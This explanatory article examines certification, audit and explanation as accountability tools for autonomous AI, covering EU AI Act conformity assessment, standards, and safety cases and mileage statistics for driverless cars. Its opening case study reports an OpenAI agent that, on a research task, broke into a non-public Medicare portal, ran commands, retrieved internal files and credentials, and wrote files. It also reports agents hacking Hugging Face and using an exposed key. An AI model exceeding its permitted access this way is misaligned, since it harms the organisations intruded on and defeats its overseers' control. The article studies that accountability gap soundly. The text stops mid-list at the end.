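# Certification, auditing and explanation requirements for autonomous AI systems

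## Accountability and the three tools that serve it

Certification, auditing and explanation are three ways of making the people behind an autonomous AI system answer for what it does. Such a system chooses or takes actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, software that turns down job or loan applicants, and agents, which are general-purpose language models that browse the web, run commands and work through long tasks alone. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output or took a particular action. Aviation authorities, accountants and courts have long used these tools, and lawmakers are now trying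 to apply them to software whose behaviour no one explicitly programmed.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI admitted the unauthorised access and apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full set of safeguards on its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), drawing on the company's statement, reports that OpenAI had given the agent a research exercise to find out how much government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had difficulty getting the figures, then found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency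 Services Australia runs. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

The government learned of the breach slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The intrusion took place before dawn on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon during a daily inbox check. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

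### Who owed an account, and to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a public administration paper about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. This definition is narrower than the usage in political speech, where "accountability" can mean almost any virtue of good government, and it makes it possible to check whether accountability exists in a given case. Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because without it an actor is merely supplying information.

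In the Medicare case the actor was OpenAI. The agent could not be the actor because nobody can put a model under a legal duty or fine it, so the account had to come from the people who trained it, set its task and gave it internet access. The forums were Services Australia, which had suffered the intrusion; the cabinet, which had to decide on a response; and a parliamentary committee, which was already holding an inquiry into AI.

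The weakest element was the obligation. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their own discretion. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, and OpenAI did come forward. But a self-imposed obligation has no deadline, and nearly twelve weeks passed between the intrusion and the email.

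OpenAI's public statement of September counts as transparency in Bovens's terms. It can inform a forum but does not amount to accountability, because nobody in particular gets to examine the speaker. Questioning came later still, on 6 October in Sydney. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, describes how Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and answered its members' questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon also delivered a statement to the press but took no questions, which is close to what Bovens calls a monologue without engagement.

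Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the first disclosure inadequate.

OpenAI has so far faced no formal consequences. In November it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI's reputation suffered, and Bovens counts having to answer in front of television cameras as an informal consequence. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies, and would require companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Information Age's *Australia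 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, for companies whose model does harm after they failed to take reasonable steps against it.

As the forum, the government had some evidence of its own. Services Australia could inspect its server, and its security staff confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was real. But a server's records do not show what task the agent was working on, which safeguards it lacked, or what led it from looking up statistics to running commands. The government depended on OpenAI for that information, and OpenAI's account changed. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of the month the company's list of what the model had retrieved from Services Australia included them. The most likely reason is that the investigation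 had progressed. Still, both versions came from the company being judged, and an outsider comparing them can do little except trust the later one.

A forum also needs a standard to judge by. OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. At one of them, the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics. According to OpenAI, whether this was a breach depends on the access policies of the agency that runs the system.

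### What each tool examines

Certification, audits and explanations supply facts and standards for accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts and assigning responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and building the capacity to sanction. Certification settles in advance which standards a system or firm has to meet. Audits gather facts and compare them with standards, and explanations trace a particular outcome to its causes. Sanctions have to come from a regulator, a court, or a customer who cancels a contract. A certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, which matters greatly where the law requires one, but an auditor can usually only report. Bovens makes the same point about public audit offices, which expose waste and mismanagement but leave parliament to put pressure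 on the minister.

| | When it happens | Who performs it | What it examines | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Before release or use, and again after major changes | An authorised body | A product, process or organisation, against set requirements | A formal statement that the requirements are met |
| Audit | At any stage, often at intervals | The firm's own staff, a customer or an independent auditor | A system's results or an organisation's conduct, against stated criteria | A report with findings and a conclusion |
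| Explanation | After a particular decision or action | The provider or deployer of the system, usually with the help of software | One decision or action | An account of the factors or steps behind it |

Product certification would probably have missed the Medicare breach, because the model was internal and nobody was going to put it on the market. The European Union's conformity assessment, which establishes whether a product meets legal requirements, is likewise a check on products. An audit of OpenAI as an organisation could have caught the conditions that made the breach possible, because the auditor would have asked whether experimental models could reach the live internet during training and who was watching them. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, and an auditor can test for both. An explanation would cover only the June episode, and would have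 to show why this agent, given this task, started running commands on a government server.

A hypothetical hiring system shows why none of the three tools can replace another. Suppose a rule allows the system to wrongly reject at most 3% of qualified applicants, and it is certified after tests put the rate at 2%. If an employer then uses it to screen 10,000 qualified people, it will wrongly reject about 200 of them. The certificate is still accurate, but it doesn't help any of those people find out what happened in their own case. Suppose one of them then gets an explanation that the system rejected her because it found no driving licence in her file, although she has one. She can contest the decision, but nobody can work out from her explanation how often the system makes this mistake, because that requires looking at many decisions. An audit could measure the rate, and could also show that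 the mistake mostly affects people with foreign licences. But the audit would come after the employer had filled the posts, and the auditor would have no power to reopen them.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), an early and influential argument for explanation as a legal tool, starts from this division of labour. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers at Harvard, asked when the law already requires people to explain their decisions. They found three conditions: the decision has affected someone other than the person who made it, there is some benefit in knowing whether it was mistaken, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. They proposed holding AI systems, for now, to roughly the same standard as people. A company would have to answer questions such as which factors mattered most, whether a different value for one of them would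 have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently, but it would not have to publish its code. They did not think explanation was always the right tool, because it costs money to build and because statistics on outcomes may serve better where people can define a bad outcome precisely and can wait for data. They saw its main use where nobody can write down in advance everything that a good decision has to take into account.

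### Why learned systems are hard to hold to account

All three tools are easier to apply to software whose rules were written by people. If a lending program refuses everyone below a certain income, an examiner can find the line of code responsible and ask who chose the number. A learned system has no such line, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical settings that its developers adjusted until the outputs on training examples were good enough. A certifier therefore has to infer from tests what the system will do in untested conditions. An auditor faces much the same problem, and an explanation often has to come from a separate method applied after the fact. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that when a system causes harm and nobody can trace its reasoning, it becomes hard to diagnose the failure or assign responsibility for it.

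Learned systems also change after release. The developer may retrain a system, and the companies that use it add instructions, data and connections to other software. A certificate or audit report describes the version examined, which may no longer be the version in use.

Accountability can also be divided between firms. The provider of a system builds it or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it on other people or in its own work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer. When a customer asks why she was refused, the bank knows her circumstances but may have no access to the model's internals, while the provider has the internals but knows nothing about her. Each can truthfully refer her to the other. The Medicare case was simple in this respect, because OpenAI had both built and deployed the model. If an Australian research firm had been running the agent under licence,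 the government would first have had to establish which of the two companies was accountable to it.

### Who does the checking

How much weight a finding deserves depends on who made it. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner is someone who relies on the result, as when a hospital tests diagnostic software before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both the organisation and those who rely on the result.

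OpenAI's search through its old training runs was a first-party check, and Services Australia's test of the reported vulnerability on its own server was a second-party check. There is no third-party check of the model itself in the public record of the case. Under Australia's plan, the government's AI Safety Institute would assess models, and companies that refuse independent checks would face penalties. That is nearer to a third-party check, but the same review recommends seconding officials to AI firms and encouraging those firms to set up research and training in Australia, so the government would not be a wholly disinterested examiner. Access also matters, because a third party that cannot see the model or the logs may learn less than the firm's own staff.

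*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, makes the best-known case for internal audit. It points out that outside auditors usually arrive after release, when the harm may already have happened, and that trade secrecy keeps them from the training data and the design decisions. Employees can examine both while there is still time to change or cancel the product. The paper borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance to lay out an audit in five stages. The auditors set its scope, map the people and teams involved, collect documents, test the system, and reflect on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Each stage leaves a written record, so a later examiner can see who knew what and when. The obvious objection is that the auditors work for the company they are auditing, and in this scheme they also measure it against principles the company chose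 for itself.

The Medicare breach supports both the argument and the objection. OpenAI's own staff found the intrusion, in records that no outsider could have searched. But they found it almost two months late, and only because another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the American AI company Hugging Face, had prompted them to look. OpenAI then did not disclose the finding outside the company for another four weeks. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that his firm would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", though the law at the time would have left that choice to Anthropic, as it had to OpenAI.

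## Certifying a product against legal requirements and standards

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to show that their systems meet a list of requirements before selling them or putting them into use. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, and similar systems.

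### A hiring tool on its way to the market

The company first classifies its own product. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, biometrics, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a listed system is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment without materially influencing the decision. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks applicants would have trouble qualifying because employers buy it to help them decide whom to interview.

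Nobody outside the company confirms this judgement in advance. A company claiming the exemption has to write down its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can ask to see the reasons. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Omnibus, would have ended the registration requirement for exempted systems. Lawmakers kept the requirement but cut two items from the registration form.

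A high-risk tool must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must explain in the technical documentation what the tool is for, how it trained and tested the tool, and why it believes the tool meets the other requirements. Smaller firms may use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission is to draw up. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and assigned responsibilities for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its AI systems.

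The next step is the conformity assessment. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 43* assigns hiring tools to a procedure called internal control, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* describes in a few sentences. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

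*EU AI Act conformity assessment explained* (Langley, 2026) lists the remaining formal steps. The company signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark (also found on toys and phone chargers) on the product, and registers it in the EU database.

After the sale, the company must monitor the tool's performance under a written plan and report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore be reportable, and the company would not have the discretion that OpenAI had in Australia. The Omnibus replaced a binding template for the monitoring plan with guidance that includes a voluntary one. The Commission must publish this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

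A system must be reassessed after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the company extends its CV-ranking tool to score video interviews, the tool needs a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A company that plans monthly retraining and documents what it will change can retrain without reassessment. How much providers can change this way will depend on how broadly authorities allow them to describe future changes.

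An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker then has to help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access. The Omnibus spelled out the duty to help and made breaches punishable by fines. It also kept a large exception, under which the maker owes no help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

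### Internal control and notified bodies

No outside body takes part in the hiring tool's assessment. Providers of some other systems must or may use a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity.

| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, law enforcement and other listed uses, except biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
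| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider's choice of Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the law on that product | Usually a notified body |

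Certification in the strict sense needs an authorised body, so a hiring tool with a CE mark is not certified. Its provider has carried out the first-party check that the law requires and declared the result. The declaration still has some force, because authorities can later demand the documentation and fine a company that supplies misleading information. The AI Office, part of the Commission, will supervise the tool if the company built it on its own general-purpose model, while a national authority will normally supervise it if the company used another firm's model.

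Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where its task requires this. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may inspect the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking compliance. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system. If the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may retest the system.

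This procedure has its own weakness, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have long criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that providers hire. A provider may not submit the same application to two notified bodies, but it can still look for a lenient one.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses without a new law. It must consider how well internal control has protected people, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There will be little evidence on the first point until providers have used internal control for a while.

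An AI safety component in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who all work for Germany's accreditation body, object that lawmakers based those requirements on the risks of the product, without considering the risks AI might add. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, need no third-party assessment, so custom-made diagnostic software can fall outside the high-risk rules even where a wrong answer could kill the patient.

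The same study found that many of the older product procedures include no audit of the maker's quality management system. The Omnibus, adopted nine days before the study appeared, largely fixes this by requiring one for AI in these products too. It also lists the types of AI for which a state can designate a notified body. Agentic AI falls into a residual category for emerging technologies, so a body competent to assess image recognition will not automatically be entitled to assess agents. Vehicles and aircraft have their own approval systems.

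### From a legal duty to a testable requirement

The Act's requirements are deliberately general. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but providers and inspectors cannot tell from that word how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject. EU product law fills such gaps with harmonised standards.

An FAQ from the European Commission describes how harmonised standards are made. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a request that names the legal requirements to cover. For AI, a joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not take part in the drafting. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission compares it with the AI Act. If the two match, the Commission cites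 the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, with an annex that shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, so an authority that believes the system breaks the law has to prove it. Providers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show compliance themselves.

The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal.

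An October 2025 draft of the standard, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows how the method works. Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a strategy for regulatory compliance. The draft requires this strategy to be documented and to cover at least five matters, including data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. For each of the Act's essential requirements, the provider chooses whether to demonstrate compliance through a cited harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, another standard, or its own technical solution. An assessor can check the document for omissions.

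The draft standard EN 18286 does not set how well an AI system has to perform. It defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customer expectations. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of AI fall detectors relies on an in-house technical solution after a thorough risk assessment. A hiring company could likewise comply fully with EN 18286 and still choose its own measure of accuracy, at least until a standard on accuracy exists.

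EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes EN 18286 as one of the first in a larger set of standards. The Commission requested standards in ten areas. Besides the one EN 18286 covers, they are risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. None of these nine appears to have had a cited standard when the Commission made its October announcement.

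CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the exceptional steps the two bodies took in October 2025 to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft could skip the formal vote if the public consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. This saves time but gives critics less chance to change a text that authorities may later have to presume adequate. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the question of openness.

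### The case for and against the delay

The European Parliament and Council cited late standards as one reason for the postponement. They also cited member states' delays in naming supervisory authorities and setting up systems for conformity assessment. They postponed the duties for the listed uses, such as hiring, by sixteen months, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to link the timetable to the availability of standards and other support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

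Biometric systems show why some delay made sense. Without a harmonised standard or a substitute specification, a provider of such a system has to go to a notified body. In August 2026 the Official Journal cited no standard and states were behind in designating notified bodies, so a provider might have had nobody to apply to. Other providers would have had to guess what compliance meant, and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared. The Commission estimated that its package of amendments, which included the delay, could save €297 million to €433 million.

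These arguments are weaker for hiring tools. Their providers use internal control, so a shortage of notified bodies would not have delayed them. They can also comply without harmonised standards, though with less legal certainty. The draft of EN 18286 states that the essential requirements support conformity assessment even where no standards exist.

The delay also widens an exemption that may never end. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before the starting date, unless its design changes significantly after that. If the hiring company lawfully sells even one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model for years without a conformity assessment. The delay gives companies sixteen more months to bring exempt systems to market, and the exemption gives them a reason to leave the design alone afterwards, even where a redesign would improve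 the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but tools sold to private employers have no such deadline, so a private firm may still be rejecting applicants in 2031 with software that nobody has ever assessed under the Act.

The Commission published a staff working document on costs and stakeholder views instead of carrying out an impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were technical and offered no policy options to compare. That argument is hard to accept for the change of dates, because an earlier date for hiring tools and a later one for biometrics was an obvious option.

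### Certifying the firm and certifying the product

Until the Act's duties apply, an employer shopping for a hiring tool is more likely to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than an EU declaration of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to handle its AI. The certifier examines the organisation rather than checking a particular system against requirements for that system, as a product certifier would.

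Certifying a management system and certifying a product call for different skills. Firms that certify management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and firms that certify products work under ISO/IEC 17065. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for notified bodies under Annex VII, because those bodies assess a system's technical documentation as well as the provider's quality management.

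An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show compliance with the AI Act, even on quality management. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for EN 18286. In principle, a firm could hold the certificate whether its hiring tool wrongly rejected 2% or 20% of qualified applicants, as long as it had a procedure for setting a target, measuring the result and acting on it. The firm also decides which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that it covers the hiring tool.

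| What the buyer sees | Who stands behind it | What the buyer may infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier | The firm has a functioning system for managing AI | How well the tool works, and whether it complies with the AI Act |
| Statement that the firm follows EN 18286 | The firm, or a certifier it has hired | If the statement is true, authorities will presume that the firm's quality management complies | Whether the tool meets the requirements on data, accuracy and oversight |
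| CE mark after internal control | The provider | The provider has checked its own file and takes legal responsibility | Whether an outsider would reach the same conclusion |
| Annex VII certificate | A notified body | An outside body examined this system and found that it complied | Later versions, and uses outside the intended purpose |

### A scheme with 95 test methods

In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe an attempt to translate legal requirements into measurements. They worked with CertX, a Swiss certification company, and began by analysing 38 documents, including EU legislation, technical standards and the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning. They derived objectives from these documents, each with one or more "means of compliance". The current version has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Some means are processes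 a developer must have in place, some are documents it must produce, and the rest are technical methods that someone must run on the model.

One objective, for instance, requires the applicant to choose performance metrics for each task, state what performance it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justify its choice. A certifier can check all of this, but the applicant still proposes the target. The scheme therefore makes "appropriate" accuracy measurable but doesn't specify how much accuracy is enough.

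For the technical part, the group identified 95 methods for testing properties such as explainability, robustness and security, and picked 50 to try out, partly based on their running time and computing requirements. The reliability tests distinguish between ordinary inputs, inputs with larger disturbances, and inputs outside the conditions the developer built the system for. For a hiring tool, these might be a normal CV, a badly scanned one, and one in a language missing from the training data. The group also built software that retrains the model and repeats the tests whenever a developer changes the code or the data. A certifier could use this software to compare a new version with the one it originally examined.

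The group tried the workflow on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. The paper does not report how either system scored or whether it would have earned a certificate, so the trials show that certifiers can run the tests but not that the tests catch dangerous systems. The scheme does not cover fairness yet, and Forster and colleagues point out that the field has no universally accepted way to measure it. This is a serious gap for hiring tools, since discrimination is one of the main reasons to regulate them. The group also expects to need new requirements and methods for large language models, whose behaviour varies with context and is hard to quantify.

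## Certifying vehicles and aircraft that learn from data

Cars and aircraft are largely exempt from the AI Act's assessment procedures. Instead, regulators are to write the Act's requirements into these industries' existing approval rules. In aviation, those rules were developed for software that people wrote line by line.

Developers of critical flight software follow the DO-178C standard. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement, so an examiner can spot missing features and code that no requirement calls for. They also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At the strictest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If thrust reversers may open only when the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling, developers must test what happens when each condition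 alone is false.

A trained network can pass an examination that traces code to requirements and tests every line, without the examiner learning anything about how the network behaves. Suppose a car uses a network to spot pedestrians. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a single photograph may be enough to exercise every line. The network's response to the photograph depends on its learned settings, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The developer trained a network because nobody can define a pedestrian precisely enough to program the definition, so the training pictures serve as the specification. If they show nobody in a wheelchair, the specification omits wheelchair users, and an examiner won't find that omission by tracing code.

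Regulators have responded by examining the reasons for believing a system is safe. For cars, the main tool is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For aircraft, European regulators propose controlling data and training as strictly as they now control code.

### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk in central Phoenix", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Here is an invented fragment for a driverless car.

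| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 40 km/h on a dry, lit street, the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. |
| Argument | The car starts braking within 0.5 seconds, after travelling 5.6 metres. Slowing by 6 metres per second every second, it needs another 10.3 metres, so it stops after about 16. |
| Evidence | Brake tests on a track, and detection times from simulated crossings and recorded street driving |
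| Assumption | The pedestrians in the tests resemble the ones on the street. |

Suppose two people carry a sofa across the street and the network takes two seconds to recognise them. The car travels 22 metres before it brakes and needs more than 32 metres in total to stop, so it hits them at about 20 km/h. The brake tests and the arithmetic were correct, but the assumption about recognition time was false. An examiner who reads the safety case beforehand can see that assumption and ask for tests with people carrying large objects.

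*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) separates legal requirements that have a measurable reference from "soft" ones that do not. For the first kind, the manufacturer runs a set of test cases and records a pass or fail for each. For a soft requirement, it has to show how the system responds in relevant situations and persuade the authority with reasoning and quantified evidence. For example, a test can establish whether a vehicle stops within 30 metres, but whether 30 metres was the right distance to test has to be argued.

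Every claim in the fragment applies only to a dry, lit street at 40 km/h. Engineers call the full list of such conditions the operational design domain. It specifies the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, and an approval covers nothing outside it. A company can make its case easier to prove by narrowing the list, but this makes the car less useful. The car must also detect when it is about to leave these conditions. If it is approved only for dry roads and rain starts, it must detect the rain and stop safely on a wet road, so the safety case needs further claims about both abilities.

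UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It gives long lists of hazards and common errors in reasoning that the case has to address, and calls for an assessor independent of the people who wrote the case. It doesn't prescribe a road test or a maximum crash rate. The company must also choose measurements that would show if an assumption fails in service, such as how often the car recognises a pedestrian late, and revise the case when one does.

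The lists are there because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that they are right. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved. An outside assessor with a checklist might have caught those hazards. Driverless cars are new enough to have some hazards that appear in neither the safety case nor the checklist, and these are harder to catch.

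### How far a car must drive to prove itself

It may seem simpler to let the car drive and count the deaths. If a fleet causes R deaths per mile on average, and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−Rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than human drivers, we need a distance at which a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

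e^(−Rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/R

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have no higher a death rate, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109). This distance is the best-known figure from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, who calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and, at the human rate, 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

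Companies released the cars anyway and are now accumulating the miles with paying passengers on board. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace it would have passed 275 million around the middle of the year. Even with no deaths, 200 million miles would rule out only death rates above 1.5 per 100 million miles, a threshold still higher than the human rate.

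In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Waymo's car did nothing wrong, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison can't simply exclude this one. Counting it raises the distance needed for the comparison from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The benchmark is also a poor match because it covers motorcycles and country roads as well as the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

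Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are about seventy times as common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues. In the first, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

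Kusano works for Waymo, but other kinds of data support the same conclusion. The pricing study reports that over 25.3 million miles, liability claims against Waymo were 88% less frequent for property damage and 92% less frequent for injury than for human drivers in general. Compared with recent cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files American crash reports. It compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with the reductions Kusano found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in the cities where they operate, but they provide little evidence about other companies' cars or about deaths.

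The formula assumes that the same driver drove every mile, but a software update can change how the vehicle drives, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero after each update. If a company drives 15 million miles between updates without a death, it can rule out only death rates above 20 per 100 million miles, about eighteen times the human rate. To keep the earlier miles, it has to argue in the safety case that the new version drives at least as safely as the old one, for instance by replaying thousands of recorded situations in a simulator. If it uses a simulator, it also has to assume that the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones. Injuries would reveal a serious deterioration sooner than deaths would, because human drivers would have about 12 reported injuries in 15 million miles.

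Near misses might give an even earlier warning. The European Commission has presented research on such indicators to UN negotiators, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The researchers used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test whether simple measurements could be used to distinguish crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. But the records come from human drivers, and driverless cars may crash for other reasons, such as failing to recognise a fallen cable, in which case following distance would give no warning.

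### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted on identical requirements twice, under two treaties. Members of a 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that treaty, so they voted for the requirements under a 1998 treaty, which does not provide for countries to accept each other's approvals.

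The version with mutual recognition, UN Regulation No. 185, will cover cars, buses and lorries and could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they too rely on both the manufacturer's documentation and tests.

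Approval under the UN rules has four main parts, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes:

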